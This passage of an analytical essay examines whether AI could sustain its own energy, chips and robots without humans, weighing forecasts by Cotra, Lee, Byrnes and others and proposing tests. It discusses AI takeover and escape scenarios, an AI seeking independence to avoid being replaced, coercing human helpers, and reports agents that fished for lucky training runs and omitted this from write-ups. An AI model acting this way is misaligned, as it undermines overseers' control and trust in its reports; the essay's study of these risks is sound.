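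Brooks's argument also matters less where engineers can redesign the job. Chip factories, for example, move wafers on overhead rails, which doesn't require robotic fingers. An AI that built new factories could design equipment for easy robotic repair, with large connectors and parts that slide out. Dexterity matters most at the beginning, when robots would have to maintain machines designed for human hands.

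### Twenty-one technologies rated by chatbots

In *The Path to Self-Sustaining AI*, Yamakawa (2024) tried to estimate the whole task by listing 21 technologies that AI would need to survive physically without people. They include self-repair, spare parts, energy supply, resource acquisition, sensing, several kinds of learning, and communication. Yamakawa drew up the list in conversation with ChatGPT and added his own knowledge.

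Yamakawa then asked chatbots to rate the difficulty of each technology from 1 (a few months to several years of work) to 5 (possibly more than a century). They rated each one for four situations: people helping on site, people helping remotely, AI systems alone on Earth, and AI systems alone in space. He did this five times, with versions of ChatGPT and Google's Gemini.

In four of the five runs, the ratings rose as human help decreased. With people on site, the technologies might take several decades. In two of these runs, the estimate for AI systems alone on Earth was a century or more for many items. In the other two, it was several decades to a century for everything except self-replication and ethical abilities. The estimates for space were more than a century in all four.

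The fifth run used Gemini in much the same way as the fourth but reversed the pattern. The technologies now came out easiest for AI systems alone in space, with most rated at about 2.5, which Yamakawa interprets as a few decades. He then worked out possible reasons with Gemini, such as plentiful sunlight and the absence of regulations. A more natural conclusion is that the method is unreliable, since nearly the same procedure gave opposite answers. Yamakawa himself warns against trusting the predictions too much.

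These ratings have other weaknesses as a forecast. The chatbots are several generations old, and they judged short descriptions rather than plans for an actual industry. The prompts didn't specify how many robots or factories the AI systems would start with, which could easily make a difference of decades. Three of the 21 items concern ethics. One of these, the ability to follow human ethical norms, got the highest difficulty rating when no people were present, although an AI population could presumably make transformers without that ability.

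Rating the items separately also misses the main difficulty of closure. An industry could have excellent technology for 20 of the 21 items and still stop because it lacks the last one. The list is more useful as a checklist. Yamakawa's most convincing observation is that faster computers can speed up research on learning, whereas experiments on hardware have to wait for physical processes. If so, scaling would help much more with some items on his list than with others.

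### How small could the first self-sufficient population be?

In the AI Impacts essay that describes killing all humans as suicide for an AI, Jeffrey Heninger argues that an AI couldn't safely assume it would be able to manage the supply chain and would need to test its skills first. Perfect hands wouldn't be enough for a robot to run a chip factory, since most people have good hands and don't know how to run one.

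If an AI tested whether it could supply its own energy and hardware, the test would warn people. Heninger thinks it is much easier to notice that a superintelligent AI is making semiconductors or maintaining its own grid than to tell whether it is lying about its goals. The AI could try to persuade or coerce people who have the necessary skills, but they are spread across many countries and companies, and it would need all the relevant ones to cooperate.

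A reader's comment below the essay objects that Heninger misses obvious ways around the obstacles because he never looks at the problem as an AI trying to solve it would. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes has described one in detail. In his scenario, all humans die at once, leaving an AI as clever as John von Neumann running on one chip, with a solar panel and two robots that it controls remotely. The robots collect more chips and panels from nearby houses, and each chip with a panel can run another copy of the AI. They also build more robots from scrap, until there are enough to start making chips.

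A critic replied that the power grid would collapse within days and that the equipment would soon break down without modern industry. Byrnes answered that the solar panel doesn't need the grid, that panels can work for 30 years, and that robots can repair one another. The critic then accepted that such an AI could rebuild the supply chain, though slowly and painfully. They had disagreed because they were imagining different starting points. A large model in a data centre loses power when the grid fails, while a small one with its own panel doesn't.

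Byrnes's scenario is possible in outline, but it starts with several things that don't exist yet. Frontier models run on many processors at once, and the robots would need to be good enough to build other robots from whatever they found. The scenario is also sensitive to luck. If each robot builds b others a year on average, and breaks beyond repair at a rate of d a year, the chance that a group of n robots eventually dies out is

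(d / b)^n

provided that b is larger than d. With one new robot per year and a two-year average life, two robots have a 25 percent chance of dying out. Ten robots have a chance of about one in a thousand. Careful repair would lower d and improve the odds, but the formula also assumes that the robots never run short of parts. A start with dozens of robots would be much safer than a start with two.

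After that, the population would need to start making new chips before too many of its old ones failed. Heninger gives processors five to seven years, while Byrnes thinks they could last for decades if the AI kept them cool and clean. Meta's training run provides a rough check. Meta traced 220 of the run's 419 interruptions to processors or their memory, equivalent to faults in about 9 percent of the processors each year. If processors were lost at that rate, 100 million scavenged ones would dwindle to about 6 million in 30 years. But Meta ran its processors very hard, and not every fault destroys a chip. If careful treatment cut the loss to 1 percent a year, about 74 million would still work after 30 years.

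Byrnes's estimate therefore looks reasonable for an AI that is in no hurry. If it is right, the AI would have decades to learn to make chips. He also expects a minimal chip industry to be far simpler than today's, which companies have optimised for cost. The AI could draw circuits with beams of electrons instead of using ASML's machines. This is much too slow for commercial production, but the equipment is easier to build, and the AI could fill huge warehouses with it. If each machine made ten processors a year, a population with a million processors that lost 1 percent of them annually would need 1,000 machines to replace them. The AI would still need a supply chain to make those machines, along with pure silicon, chemicals, vacuum pumps and replacement solar panels.

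Heninger and Byrnes could both be right, because a small group of robots might well succeed and an AI that cared about surviving might still refuse to bet on it. A 25 percent chance of failure is a terrible risk if the alternative is to wait while people build more robots. Byrnes also assumes the robots have the planet to themselves. If people were still alive and opposed to them, the robots would have to defend the solar panels they collected.

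## Could rising capability bring about self-sufficiency by itself?

Byrnes's two robots have to rebuild an industry after everyone has died. While people are alive they could build a self-sufficient industry much faster, and they might do it without meaning to, by automating one profitable job after another. This is the most serious threat to the insufficiency claim. The argument has five steps:

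1. As AI becomes more capable, it takes over the work of AI research, and progress speeds up.
2. This research produces systems that can learn new skills, including physical ones, from far less data than today's systems need.
3. Companies put these systems to work in mines, chip factories and power stations, because skilled workers are scarce and automation pays.
4. Robots take over the remaining jobs, including building and repairing robots.
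5. Eventually the whole production chain could keep going if everyone stopped work, although nobody set out to make it independent.

Most of these steps come from Cotra. For the whole chain to be more likely than not, each step needs a probability of about 87 percent on average, given the steps before it, so someone could think every step likely and still doubt the conclusion.

### Adequacy, parity and supremacy

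In *Planned Obsolescence*, Cotra measures progress along this route by asking what would happen to a sector's output if people stopped working in it. Let Y be the output when people and machines work together, Y_M the output of the machines alone, and Y_H the output of people without the machines. Cotra's three milestones are then

adequacy: Y_M > 0

parity: Y_M > Y_H

supremacy: Y_M > Y

At adequacy, the machines can just about make progress without people, however slowly. At parity, losing the machines would do more damage than losing the people, though people may still be better at many parts of the work. At supremacy, output would rise if people left. Chess has reached this point, since a person paired with a chess program makes its play worse unless they accept every move.

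No major sector has reached even adequacy. In Cotra's farming example, Y_M is still zero, but Y_H is so small that farming would reach parity soon after it reached adequacy.

Cotra applies the milestones to AI research and to AI production, which covers everything from power plants to chip factories and their equipment. She thinks AI research is close to adequacy and wouldn't be shocked if it were already there. Adequacy would be easy to miss, because no company would hand its research to AI systems that could barely do it. She expects research parity a couple of years after adequacy, and research supremacy within another year. Production would follow as companies deployed the resulting systems and built enough robots for them to control.

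Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, by Ryan Greenblatt, gives Cotra's median dates as early 2030 for research parity and mid-2032 for production parity. Greenblatt's own medians are early 2031 and late 2034, though his second milestone also requires parity in fighting wars. He warns that the gap between two medians overstates the usual wait between the events, because each forecast allows for some very long delays that push the later median back. His medians for research parity and for AI that outperforms top experts are about 3.5 years apart, but once research parity had happened, he would expect the second milestone about 1.75 years later.

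Production adequacy is the milestone closest to self-sufficiency, but it may fall slightly short. An industry that made a few robots a year without people would be adequate by Cotra's definition, but it would still die out if more robots broke down each year than it made.

### Can AI do AI research yet?

AI systems already do parts of the job. In July 2026 OpenAI announced that GPT-5.6 Sol had post-trained a smaller model, Luna (post-training is the training that follows pretraining). The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* reports that, from a short prompt, Sol found the training settings, chose the processors and ran the script. An OpenAI employee later added context about the achievement. In any case, running a training script is quite different from inventing a training method.

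Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, directly tested whether AI models can invent a training technique. Their team at Epoch AI chose a recent one, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. They gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5, neither of which had seen the technique, 3,000 hours of processor time each to develop something comparable. The agents had no internet access and had to come up with the ideas, write the code, run the experiments and interpret the results.

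Sol's method achieved 35 percent of the human technique's gain on a generous reading, but it also slowed training. At equal training time, the figure fell to 15 percent, and Sol seems to have achieved that by copying older methods. Fable 5's method did not improve performance. Both agents repeated nearly identical training runs and picked the lucky ones, which made their methods look better than they were. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its final write-up barely mentioned them.

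Newer models, whose training data probably included the original paper, did better but still couldn't match its result. GPT-6 Astra scored highest by partly rebuilding the human technique, which it didn't credit. Fable 5.1 tried the same but stopped after several failed experiments. These agents had trouble carrying out a good idea even when they had identified it.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could handle questions without a fixed score to improve. It used the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. An agent based on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days and $3,000 of model use to answer each question, plus processor time for experiments. The researchers who wrote those papers then reviewed the agent's work.

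The agents did all the engineering without help and proposed directions much like those the researchers had taken. But they tested their ideas on small or artificial datasets and presented the weak negative results as findings. They gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and spent less than half of their money. The reviewers scored the papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

Bias is unlikely to explain the rejections, even though the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approaches. The agents also sent their drafts to AI reviewers, which never recommended acceptance in dozens of rounds. When a review found a flaw, the agents usually added a caveat and carried on. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol failed in much the same ways.

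Poor judgement also limited the agents that Greenblatt tested in early 2026. They did what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work on large software projects that were easy to check automatically, but made a few days' to just over a week's progress on a hard AI research task, mostly because they were bad at finding ideas and choosing between them. Automatic checks let an agent recover from the kind of bad decision that can waste weeks in a research project.

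Greenblatt thinks that judgement improves more slowly than other skills and that, in areas reinforcement learning doesn't cover, it depends heavily on pretraining. If so, the sharp drop in pretraining loss since February 2026 is a reason to expect better judgement soon. Owen and Bye say that recent models score far better than those of a year ago would have. Given this progress and the rapid growth in time horizons that Kinniment and colleagues measured, the failures of mid-2026 are a weak basis for predicting what AI will be unable to do in 2030.

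### Is AI speeding up its own development?

The best evidence would come from inside the AI companies, and Google's evidence seems to conflict. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report from October, found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D" and that people were still involved as parts of the work became automated. According to Decrypt's October account of the report, AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code, but about 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The company's internal capability index had been rising at a steady rate.

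In an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains. According to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), he meant that AI systems help scientists design, train and debug successor systems. Faisal's *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (2026) adds that Google released four Gemini 4 models in five weeks, and that Kavukcuoglu did not claim the process could run on its own.

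Both statements could be true. The report is about whether progress has sped up, and Kavukcuoglu was talking about what produces that progress. If new ideas get harder to find each year, a lab might need increasing help from AI to stay on its old trend. Releasing four variants of a model quickly doesn't mean the best model is improving faster. The report is better evidence on step 1, which requires progress to speed up, although it came out before three of the four releases.

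Researchers disagree about what will happen next. Toner, Beers and colleagues, in *When AI Builds AI*, report that some observers expect AI to automate its own research fully, while others see it as one more software tool. Part of the disagreement is about bottlenecks. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* divides the work into more than sixty tasks and rates how far AI automates each. If AI speeds up a fraction p of the work by a factor of s and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole job speeds up by a factor of

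1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Computer engineers use Amdahl's law to work out how much a faster component speeds up a whole machine. A commenter in the discussion thread *Couldn't the Amdahl's Law argument work in the opposite direction* applies it to AI research. If AI gives no help with 1 percent of the work, the research as a whole can't go more than 100 times faster. The commenter allows that a brilliant choice of experiments could partly make up for slow steps elsewhere.

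Faster research would also speed up only part of AI progress, because hardware and spending depend on chip factories and investors. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, estimate that effective computation grows about tenfold each year. Better hardware contributes a factor of roughly 1.5, higher spending 2.5, and better algorithms 3. If AI tripled the pace of research on algorithms, they would contribute a factor of 3³ = 27 a year. Total growth would then be about a hundredfold a year, which is double the current pace when measured in powers of ten.

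The effect would be much larger if each improvement made the next one come sooner. Suppose AI capability doubles in a year, and every later doubling takes 80 percent as long as the one before. The total time for any number of doublings would then be less than

1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + … = 5 years

Genewein and colleagues call this hyperbolic growth. It can't go on forever, and they expect physical limits to bend the curve into an S shape, but nobody knows when. Their report leaves out general robotics, so it supports the first step of the argument far more than the steps that involve factories.

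### Ten years or fifty?

In their conversation, Cotra and Lee disagree by decades about when AI is likely to become self-sufficient. Cotra thinks it is more likely than not within ten years, and had already called it plausible within five to ten years in *Self-sufficient AI* (Cotra, 2026). Lee's median is 50 years, and he gives it less than a 10 percent chance within 20.

Lee bases his forecast on years of reporting about robots. Six years before the conversation, he visited a university where Starship robots delivered lunches. The robots worked well, and he wrote that they would soon be everywhere. They still aren't, and he suspects the costs of repair and human help left too little profit. Waymo's driverless cars took much longer than he expected to go from handling 99 percent of situations to handling nearly all of them, and building enough cars will take years more.

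Cotra thinks that software was the main thing holding back self-driving cars, and that the same is true of humanoid robots. If so, better AI could make existing robots useful quite suddenly. Lee thinks the robots' bodies are inadequate too, especially the hands, and that it would take 10 to 20 years to get from a good prototype to 100 million or a billion affordable robots.

Cotra asked whether it would be right to extrapolate if everyone agreed that the robots were good enough and production was doubling every year. At a starting rate of 10,000 a year, manufacturers would have made about 10 million robots after 10 years, 100 million after 13 and a billion after 17. They would reach the last two totals within Lee's own range of 10 to 20 years. Cotra and Lee therefore disagree more about whether the doubling has begun than about how long it takes to build a robot workforce.

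The calculation is also a problem for Cotra's forecast. Ten million robots in ten years would be enough only if an AI population could get by with relatively few bodies. Reaching 100 million in the same time would require production to grow about 2.6-fold every year. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up?* gives two reasons not to extrapolate too confidently from the fast growth so far. Most buyers want humanoid robots for research or marketing, and doubling production is much easier from a few hundred robots than from half a million.

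Lee also worries about repair. He imagines a robot that has to go back to the factory every week because a motor in its elbow wears out. If 10 million robots each needed two hours of repair a week, the work would occupy 500,000 people full-time. Robots that were skilful enough could do it themselves, using only a small part of the fleet's time. So frequent breakdowns needn't prevent self-sufficiency, but they would make skilled repair one of the first jobs that robots had to master.

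### Knowledge that nobody has written down

Lee asks what would happen if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but the machines and textbooks remained. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Thousands of people in Taiwan know which settings a particular machine needs, or what problem will occur without them, and much of this is tacit knowledge that they haven't written down.

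Cotra answers that companies would profit from automating these jobs, so they would train AI systems on them while the experts were still there to learn from. Cotra also argues that a sufficiently intelligent AI could work out what it didn't know by reading the textbooks, doing the job badly at first and learning from its mistakes.

Epoch AI's experiment gives some support to Lee. Models that knew a published training method still couldn't reproduce its full benefit, even though they were working in software, where experiments are fast and nothing breaks. In a chip factory, experiments would be much slower and mistakes would do more damage. But Cotra's forecast assumes that AI becomes much better at learning and that companies spend years training it on physical work, and the models in the experiment had neither advantage.

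Cotra's first answer also depends on how the experts' employers automate the work. If they did it gradually, machines would acquire the experts' knowledge as a by-product. In Lee's version, as in the removal test, everyone leaves at once. The same AI could fail the test if the engineers left tomorrow but pass it after working alongside them for ten years.

### The last few per cent of the work

Lee doubts that companies would gain much by removing the last people from chip factories. They would save some wages, but the machines wouldn't necessarily run faster, and most of the routine work is probably automated already. Cotra replies that AI companies want more chips than TSMC can make, and that automation would let TSMC build more factories, including in countries without enough trained workers. Lee agrees that more factories would be very profitable, but suspects that they lack expertise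 rather than workers.

He expects companies to automate 95 to 99 percent of a job and hire someone for the rest. A specialised robot can pack boxes all day if a person brings it the parts. Mines need people on site, and somebody has to climb telephone poles and crawl under floors to connect cables. Because these tasks are spread around the world, even small amounts of human work add up to many workers.

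An example shows why a company might stop automating at 99 percent. Suppose a plant employed 1,000 people at $60,000 a year each, and automation has replaced all but ten of them. Replacing the last ten would save $600,000 a year. If this required a robot that cost $50 million to develop, the investment would take about 83 years to pay off.

General-purpose robots would change this calculation, and Cotra expects them to do most of the remaining work. If one $50 million robot design could replace the last ten workers at each of 1,000 plants, it would save $600 million a year, enough to cover the development cost in a month. The plants would still have to buy the robots, but they wouldn't each need a new invention.

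Cotra expects AI to learn physical work such as mining, construction and repair in a similar way to intellectual work. Engineers first automated arithmetic and chess with specialised programs, and language models later learned coding, conversation and essay writing at about the same time. The comparison is reasonable, but the shortage of touch data that Brooks describes could make physical skills slower to learn.

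The last 1 percent of the work affects self-sufficiency much more than productivity. Amdahl's law allows a hundredfold speed-up if people are available to do that work, but output could fall to zero without them, as it would on a modern farm. A sector could therefore become enormously productive without reaching Cotra's first milestone, and its productivity figures wouldn't show how far it was from that milestone.

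### Growing machines instead of building them

Cotra also considers a route that avoids most of this industry. Superintelligent AI systems in a data centre might direct people and robots in laboratory experiments to develop tiny, partly biological machines that can copy themselves. Cells already copy themselves using ordinary chemicals and little energy, so physics allows something of the kind.

Such machines would have closure from the start, which is hard to achieve in a factory. They would make their own parts and wouldn't need stored spares or human repair workers. But Cotra's definition requires the AI population to survive, and a self-copying microbe isn't an AI. The machines would also have to grow something that could run the AI's software, or maintain the computers it already had.

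Lee doesn't rule this out, though he thinks it might take decades. He points out that aeroplanes are better than birds in many ways, but nobody knows how to build a machine that is as energy-efficient as a bird and can also land on a branch. Cuts heal because living cells repair themselves, and manufacturing has no equivalent.

Cotra and Lee disagree most sharply about how quickly extremely intelligent systems could discover radically new technology. Genewein and colleagues caution that even an AI far more capable than people might be unable to reshape matter with tiny robots. Laboratory experiments take time, and no current result shows how many of them better reasoning could make unnecessary. This route to self-sufficiency deserves some probability, but it is the hardest part of Cotra's forecast to check.

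### Would capable AI seek self-sufficiency?

The five steps don't require an AI to want independence. Companies and their customers supply the motive, so an industry could become able to run without people even if every AI system in it only followed instructions.

The engineer Eric Drexler thinks AI in general could work this way. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, he treats intelligence as a resource that people can organise, not as a single being with interests of its own. One system might draft plans for a power station and others look for faults, while people choose which plan to build. A system trained to design turbines needn't acquire an animal's drive to survive.

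If everyone disappeared, what happened to an industry of this kind would depend partly on the instructions people had left. It might stop, even though it had all the necessary skills, because nobody would be there to order new turbines. It might also carry on for centuries if its last instructions were to keep the power on and replace whatever broke.

An AI with goals of its own would have a more direct reason to secure its energy and hardware, but it might not help with step 1. Salib (2024) argues in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* that a more capable successor would threaten an AI for the same reasons that a more capable AI might threaten people.

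Salib illustrates this with an AI that developers have rewarded for making paper clips. During training it may come to value bending metal, because bending usually earned the reward. If it then trains a successor on the same reward, the successor may find that casting metal works better and come to value that instead. The successor would then be wasting metal by the first AI's standards, and might destroy the first AI to get more. Copying the reward wouldn't prevent this, because the goals a system learns can differ from the reward that trained it.

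Salib thinks that whether an AI would hold back from improving itself depends on the order in which it gains three abilities: improving itself, recognising the danger of doing so, and making a successor share its goals. Salib thinks recognising the danger is the easiest of these and ensuring shared goals the hardest, so an AI would see the risk before it could improve itself safely, and would then pause. In three of the six possible orders, however, the AI could ensure shared goals before it recognised the danger, and it would have little reason to stop.

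This argument is weaker while people direct the research. Google's systems help build their successors because staff tell them to, and nothing in the company's account suggests that the systems resist. Salib's prediction is about AI that has its own goals and some say in whether it does this work.

It also applies to self-improvement more than to self-sufficiency. Salib considers faster hardware a relatively low-risk improvement, because the AI could keep its existing goals, though people might notice it building a chip factory. An AI that feared its successors might have an extra reason to seek independence, because the people who run its data centre could replace it with one.

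### What would deserve the credit?

Suppose companies have automated the whole production chain by 2036. Cotra could say that rising capability led to self-sufficiency, much as she predicted. A defender of the insufficiency claim could answer that managers, engineers and legislators reorganised industry, and that capable AI was only one of their tools. Both would have the facts right, since automating the chain took both capable AI and the people who reorganised industry around it.

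People face the same problem when they explain a fire. A match needs oxygen to burn, but we usually say the match caused the fire, because oxygen is nearly always there. In a laboratory that keeps oxygen out, we would blame the leak that let it in. If companies can be relied on to automate whatever AI can do, their reorganisation is like the oxygen, and we can call rising capability the cause of self-sufficiency. If the reorganisation depends on unusual laws, subsidies or decisions, these are a large part of the cause.

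The supply chain gives some reason to doubt that reorganisation would be automatic. Globaia's map includes 32 stages that are each dominated by a single company, country or site. If each stage had a 95 percent chance of automating completely, independently of the others, the chance that all 32 would do so is 0.95³², or about 19 percent. The true chance could be much higher, because competitors could replace a holdout and the same pressures would affect every stage. But a strong general tendency to automate isn't enough when every stage has to automate.

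In a comment on the Alignment Forum's copy of *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, a reader suggests that AI has so far contributed to its own progress mainly by earning money. Impressive models attract customers, whose payments buy more computing power. The commenter guesses that by the early 2030s this could give developers about ten times the computing power they would otherwise have. On this view, scaling leads to more scaling only because investors and customers keep paying for it.

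The order of events would help show how much of the reorganisation was due to rising capability. Greenblatt explains in the same discussion that if AI progress is very fast, AI will probably surpass top experts before there are enough robots to run an industry. The robots would then follow quickly, with AI doing much of the work of designing and building them, and we could fairly credit capability with the reorganisation. If progress is slower, companies could fill their factories with robots while AI was still within the human range. Much of the reorganisation would then have come from years of ordinary investment, and a further increase in capability might only complete it.

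Cotra's biological route would be the clearest case of rising capability bringing about self-sufficiency by itself. If an AI designed self-copying machines in one laboratory and those machines then sustained it, it would be self-sufficient without anyone first automating the mines or the chip factories.

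## What evidence would count against the claim?

Cotra and her critics could agree on every fact about how companies automated the production chain and still both claim to have been right. To avoid this, they would have to agree now on what counts as a reorganisation, then look for evidence that is likely under one view and surprising under the other.

### Why the definitions have to come first

If nobody defines "structural reorganisation" beforehand, no evidence can count against the insufficiency claim. The claim holds if AI never becomes self-sustaining, and if AI does become self-sustaining, a defender can call whatever changed in industry the reorganisation.

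The philosopher Karl Popper thought that a scientific theory must make predictions that could prove wrong. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains that he still let scientists rescue a theory after a failed prediction, provided the repair led to new predictions that could also fail. When Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's laws predicted, astronomers supposed that an unseen planet was pulling on it. They calculated where the planet had to be, which led to the discovery of Neptune in 1846. Popper contrasted them with Marxists who blamed counter-revolutionaries for the survival of capitalism but made no new predictions.

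Defenders of the insufficiency claim could make either move. Suppose they predict that no power station will run without people, and then one in Texas does. If they reply that a state subsidy made the difference, and that states without one won't get such power stations, they are doing what the astronomers did. But no evidence could count against the claim if they reply only that some reorganisation must have happened.

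Cotra's side has a different problem, because "AI will be self-sufficient one day" can't be refuted unless it comes with a date. It resembles the encyclopedia's example "unicorns exist", which no failed search can refute because there is always somewhere else to look. Cotra does give a date: she thinks it more likely than not that if humans died out in early 2036, AI could survive without them. If it couldn't, that would count against her view but wouldn't disprove it, because she gave only a probability.

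A testable version of the insufficiency claim might predict that no AI population will keep its own power supply going for a year without human labour before the end of 2036. The prediction wouldn't apply if success depended on a government paying for most of the automation, a new law letting AI own property, or a new kind of AI that repairs itself. Success by any other means would count as a consequence of rising capability, including through larger models, robots bought at market prices, or factories refitted out of company profits. Cotra suggests in *Planned Obsolescence* that AI companies could take over the work of suppliers that were slow to automate, so the two sides would also need to agree on how to classify such takeovers.

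The list of exceptions has to be short. If it had ten entries, each with an independent 20 percent chance of happening within the decade, the chance of at least one happening would be 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89 percent. A defender of the claim who could point to any of them would usually have an excuse. An exception should therefore count only if the success depended on it. For example, a new company law in Delaware wouldn't explain the success of robots in Texas that never used it.

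The exception for AI that repairs itself also needs a definition. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), a paper on AI consciousness, describes a system that manages its own energy supply, temperature, hardware and memory without relying on outside infrastructure. An engineer could check whether a system does this. The paper also requires this self-maintenance to come from the system's organisation and not from a programmed goal. That might matter for consciousness, but an AI that repaired its turbines because someone had told it to would last just as long.

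### What a single success would refute

If robots directed by an AI ran a power station for many years without people, supplying its fuel and making all its spare parts, the present-dependence claim would no longer be true for energy. It would still have been true in 2026. The impossibility claim would be false for energy, provided the AI was of the present kind. Both claims would fail completely once the machines could also replace their own processors.

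The insufficiency claim might survive, depending on how the power station came to run this way. The claim would fail for energy if the owner had simply bought a better model and more robots, but it would hold if a government had spent ten years and a large budget redesigning power stations for robots. Inspecting the finished power station wouldn't reveal which had happened, so the evidence has to include a record of how it was built and who paid.

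The delay between robots becoming able to do a job and taking it over would help test the claim. Cotra expects adoption to follow ability within a couple of years. If robots could do a job in 2030 and had taken it over almost everywhere by 2032, the change would look like an ordinary result of rising capability. If people were still doing the job in 2040, it would be hard to argue that only capability had been missing.

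### Taking the people away

The most important result of the removal test is how long output lasts after human labour stops, because this distinguishes a system that maintains itself from one that is running on reserves. A data centre with full fuel tanks and a storeroom of processors might work perfectly for a month and then stop for good, while a self-maintaining industry might lose half its output on the first day and keep producing the other half for a century. A test that ended after a week would make the data centre look more independent.

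The test also requires a threshold. For an earlier forecast, Cotra defined full automation of AI research as the point when the leading company could fire its whole technical staff and lose less than 25 percent of its speed. She calls this number "pretty arbitrary" in *Planned Obsolescence*. Her threshold measures how much people contribute, but self-sufficiency depends on whether they are necessary. An industry that lost 90 percent of its output without people would be far below Cotra's threshold for research, but it could still be self-sufficient if it could sustain the remaining 10 percent.

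A company could run this test on one site, though nobody can run it on the whole economy. It would send everyone home, disconnect any remote operators and watch what the machines did. When Cotra imagined removing the people from AI research, she expected the agents to get stuck and progress to stop within weeks.

Testing sites one at a time could make an industry look more self-sustaining than it is. Five hundred repair robots might be able to keep any one factory running after it lost its staff, but be far too few to do so for a hundred factories at once. Testers could also check the chip factory, the power station and the mine but overlook the plant that makes the pumps, in which case every test could succeed and the industry would still depend on people.

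Testers could use government input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other industry, to trace an industry's purchases back to their sources and look for any that still came from human workers. *The AI Industrial Explosion* uses the US tables to calculate how fast a fully automated economy could reproduce its own equipment, and finds that it could double in size in about a year with no other improvement in technology. The calculation assumes full automation, so it isn't evidence that full automation will happen.

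### Counting the people

Cotra wants a map of what people and robots do at each stage of AI production. In her conversation with Lee, she proposes using it to track how the number of people needed, which she guesses is tens of millions, shrinks over time. Tracking that number is more practical than waiting for a complete removal test, because it could show a trend years before anything became self-sufficient.

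Counting these people is difficult because most of them don't work only for AI. Suppose a power station has 500 workers and sends 2 percent of its electricity to AI data centres. AI's proportional share of the workforce is ten people, but ten people couldn't run the station. If it takes at least 200 people to run it, then AI needs 200 people there.

The count should also be for a fixed number of AIs. If the number of running AIs grew tenfold while the number of people needed for each one fell by 80 percent, the total number of people needed would double. That total would suggest growing dependence even though each AI needed fewer people. It would be more useful to count how many people it takes to sustain, say, a million copies of a leading model, and to repeat the count every year.

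A rough calculation shows what Cotra's forecast implies. If AI now needs 30 million people, that number has to fall tenfold about seven and a half times to reach one. At one tenfold fall every three years, this would take about 22 years. Doing it in ten years would require a tenfold fall about every 16 months.

The number of human workers needed needn't fall smoothly, and Cotra and Lee expect it to fall in different ways. If general-purpose robots do most of the remaining work, as Cotra thinks, the last few million workers could become unnecessary at almost the same time. Lee expects a little human work to remain in a great many places, and he doesn't find it plausible that an AI civilisation of reasonable size could get by with only thousands of people.

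The insufficiency claim would gain real support if models kept improving for many years while the number of people needed for a fixed AI population hardly moved, and more if robots had already shown that they could do the work. The last few years don't show whether this has happened, because nobody has published that number for any date. Capability has risen enormously and the energy and chip industries are still short of workers, but far more AI is running now than a few years ago, so the number of people needed for each AI could have fallen a long way without anyone noticing.

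The number of people AI needs would matter well before it reached zero. Cotra points out that if AI needed only hundreds or thousands of people, an AI trying to take over might manage with a small group of coerced or willing helpers.

### Two tests of closure

*An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (Chojecki, 2025) takes some steps toward a test of self-maintenance for software. It proposes levels of autonomy, and an agent has to pass tests called maintenance closure and expansion closure to reach the higher levels.

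For maintenance closure, the agent has to keep working while its surroundings change. Testers alter websites and update software, and nobody may patch the agent. If C(t) is its overall capability score on day t, it passes if

C(t) ≥ α × C(0)

for Y days. At the lowest level that includes the test, α is 0.8 and Y is 7, so the agent has to keep at least 80 percent of its starting score for a week. Robots have to last 14 days while testers change the loads they carry, the friction, the lighting and the robots' built-in software.

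Expansion closure requires the agent to find a new kind of tool, install it and do significantly better on tasks that need it. Testers then disable the tool. If the improvement doesn't disappear, something else caused it. They also compare the agent with a frozen copy of itself. In one of Chojecki's examples, both start at 0.78. The agent's score rises to 0.84 and the frozen copy's to 0.80, so only 0.04 of the agent's improvement is credited to the agent.

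Chojecki presents these tests as a specification and hasn't run them on real agents. They also permit a lot of human help. The rule against patches forbids people to repair the agent but lets them run the power station that supplies it. An agent could pass both tests and still stop within minutes if the electricity failed, so passing them would show a much weaker property than the closure biologists find in cells.

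One can adapt maintenance closure to physical systems by measuring something like electricity delivered or the number of working processors, and by banning human labour and imported parts. The trial would need to last far longer than 14 days, because a part that lasts five years on average and fails at random has less than a 1 percent chance of failing in that time. A 14-day trial would provide almost no evidence about whether the machines could replace it. Over seven years, about three quarters of such parts would fail.

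Testers could save time by removing a random tenth of every kind of part at the start and checking whether the machines replace them. This would be especially useful for transformers, which can work for decades. Testers would also have to limit stockpiles, because eight years of spare parts would keep an industry running through a seven-year trial even if it made none.

To show physical expansion closure, the machines would have to build a plant that makes something they used to import, such as bearings, and so raise their material closure. A plant built by human contractors would show only that somebody had paid for it. If testers shut the machines' plant, the need for imports should return. Epoch AI expects robots that help build robots to become important only after companies have deployed many capable ones. Until then, fast growth in robot production would mostly reflect the capacity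 of human-run factories.

### Grading the evidence

Evidence that AI has stopped depending on people for a particular resource could be graded like this:

| Resource | Weak evidence | Moderate evidence | Decisive evidence | Look-alikes that shouldn't count | Minimum duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | An AI runs a power station's controls while people do the repairs | Robots do all the operation and repair, using parts and fuel from human-run companies | Machines also supply the fuel and make the parts | Buying electricity; owning a solar farm that contractors maintain; living off stored fuel | One year for moderate evidence; seven for decisive |
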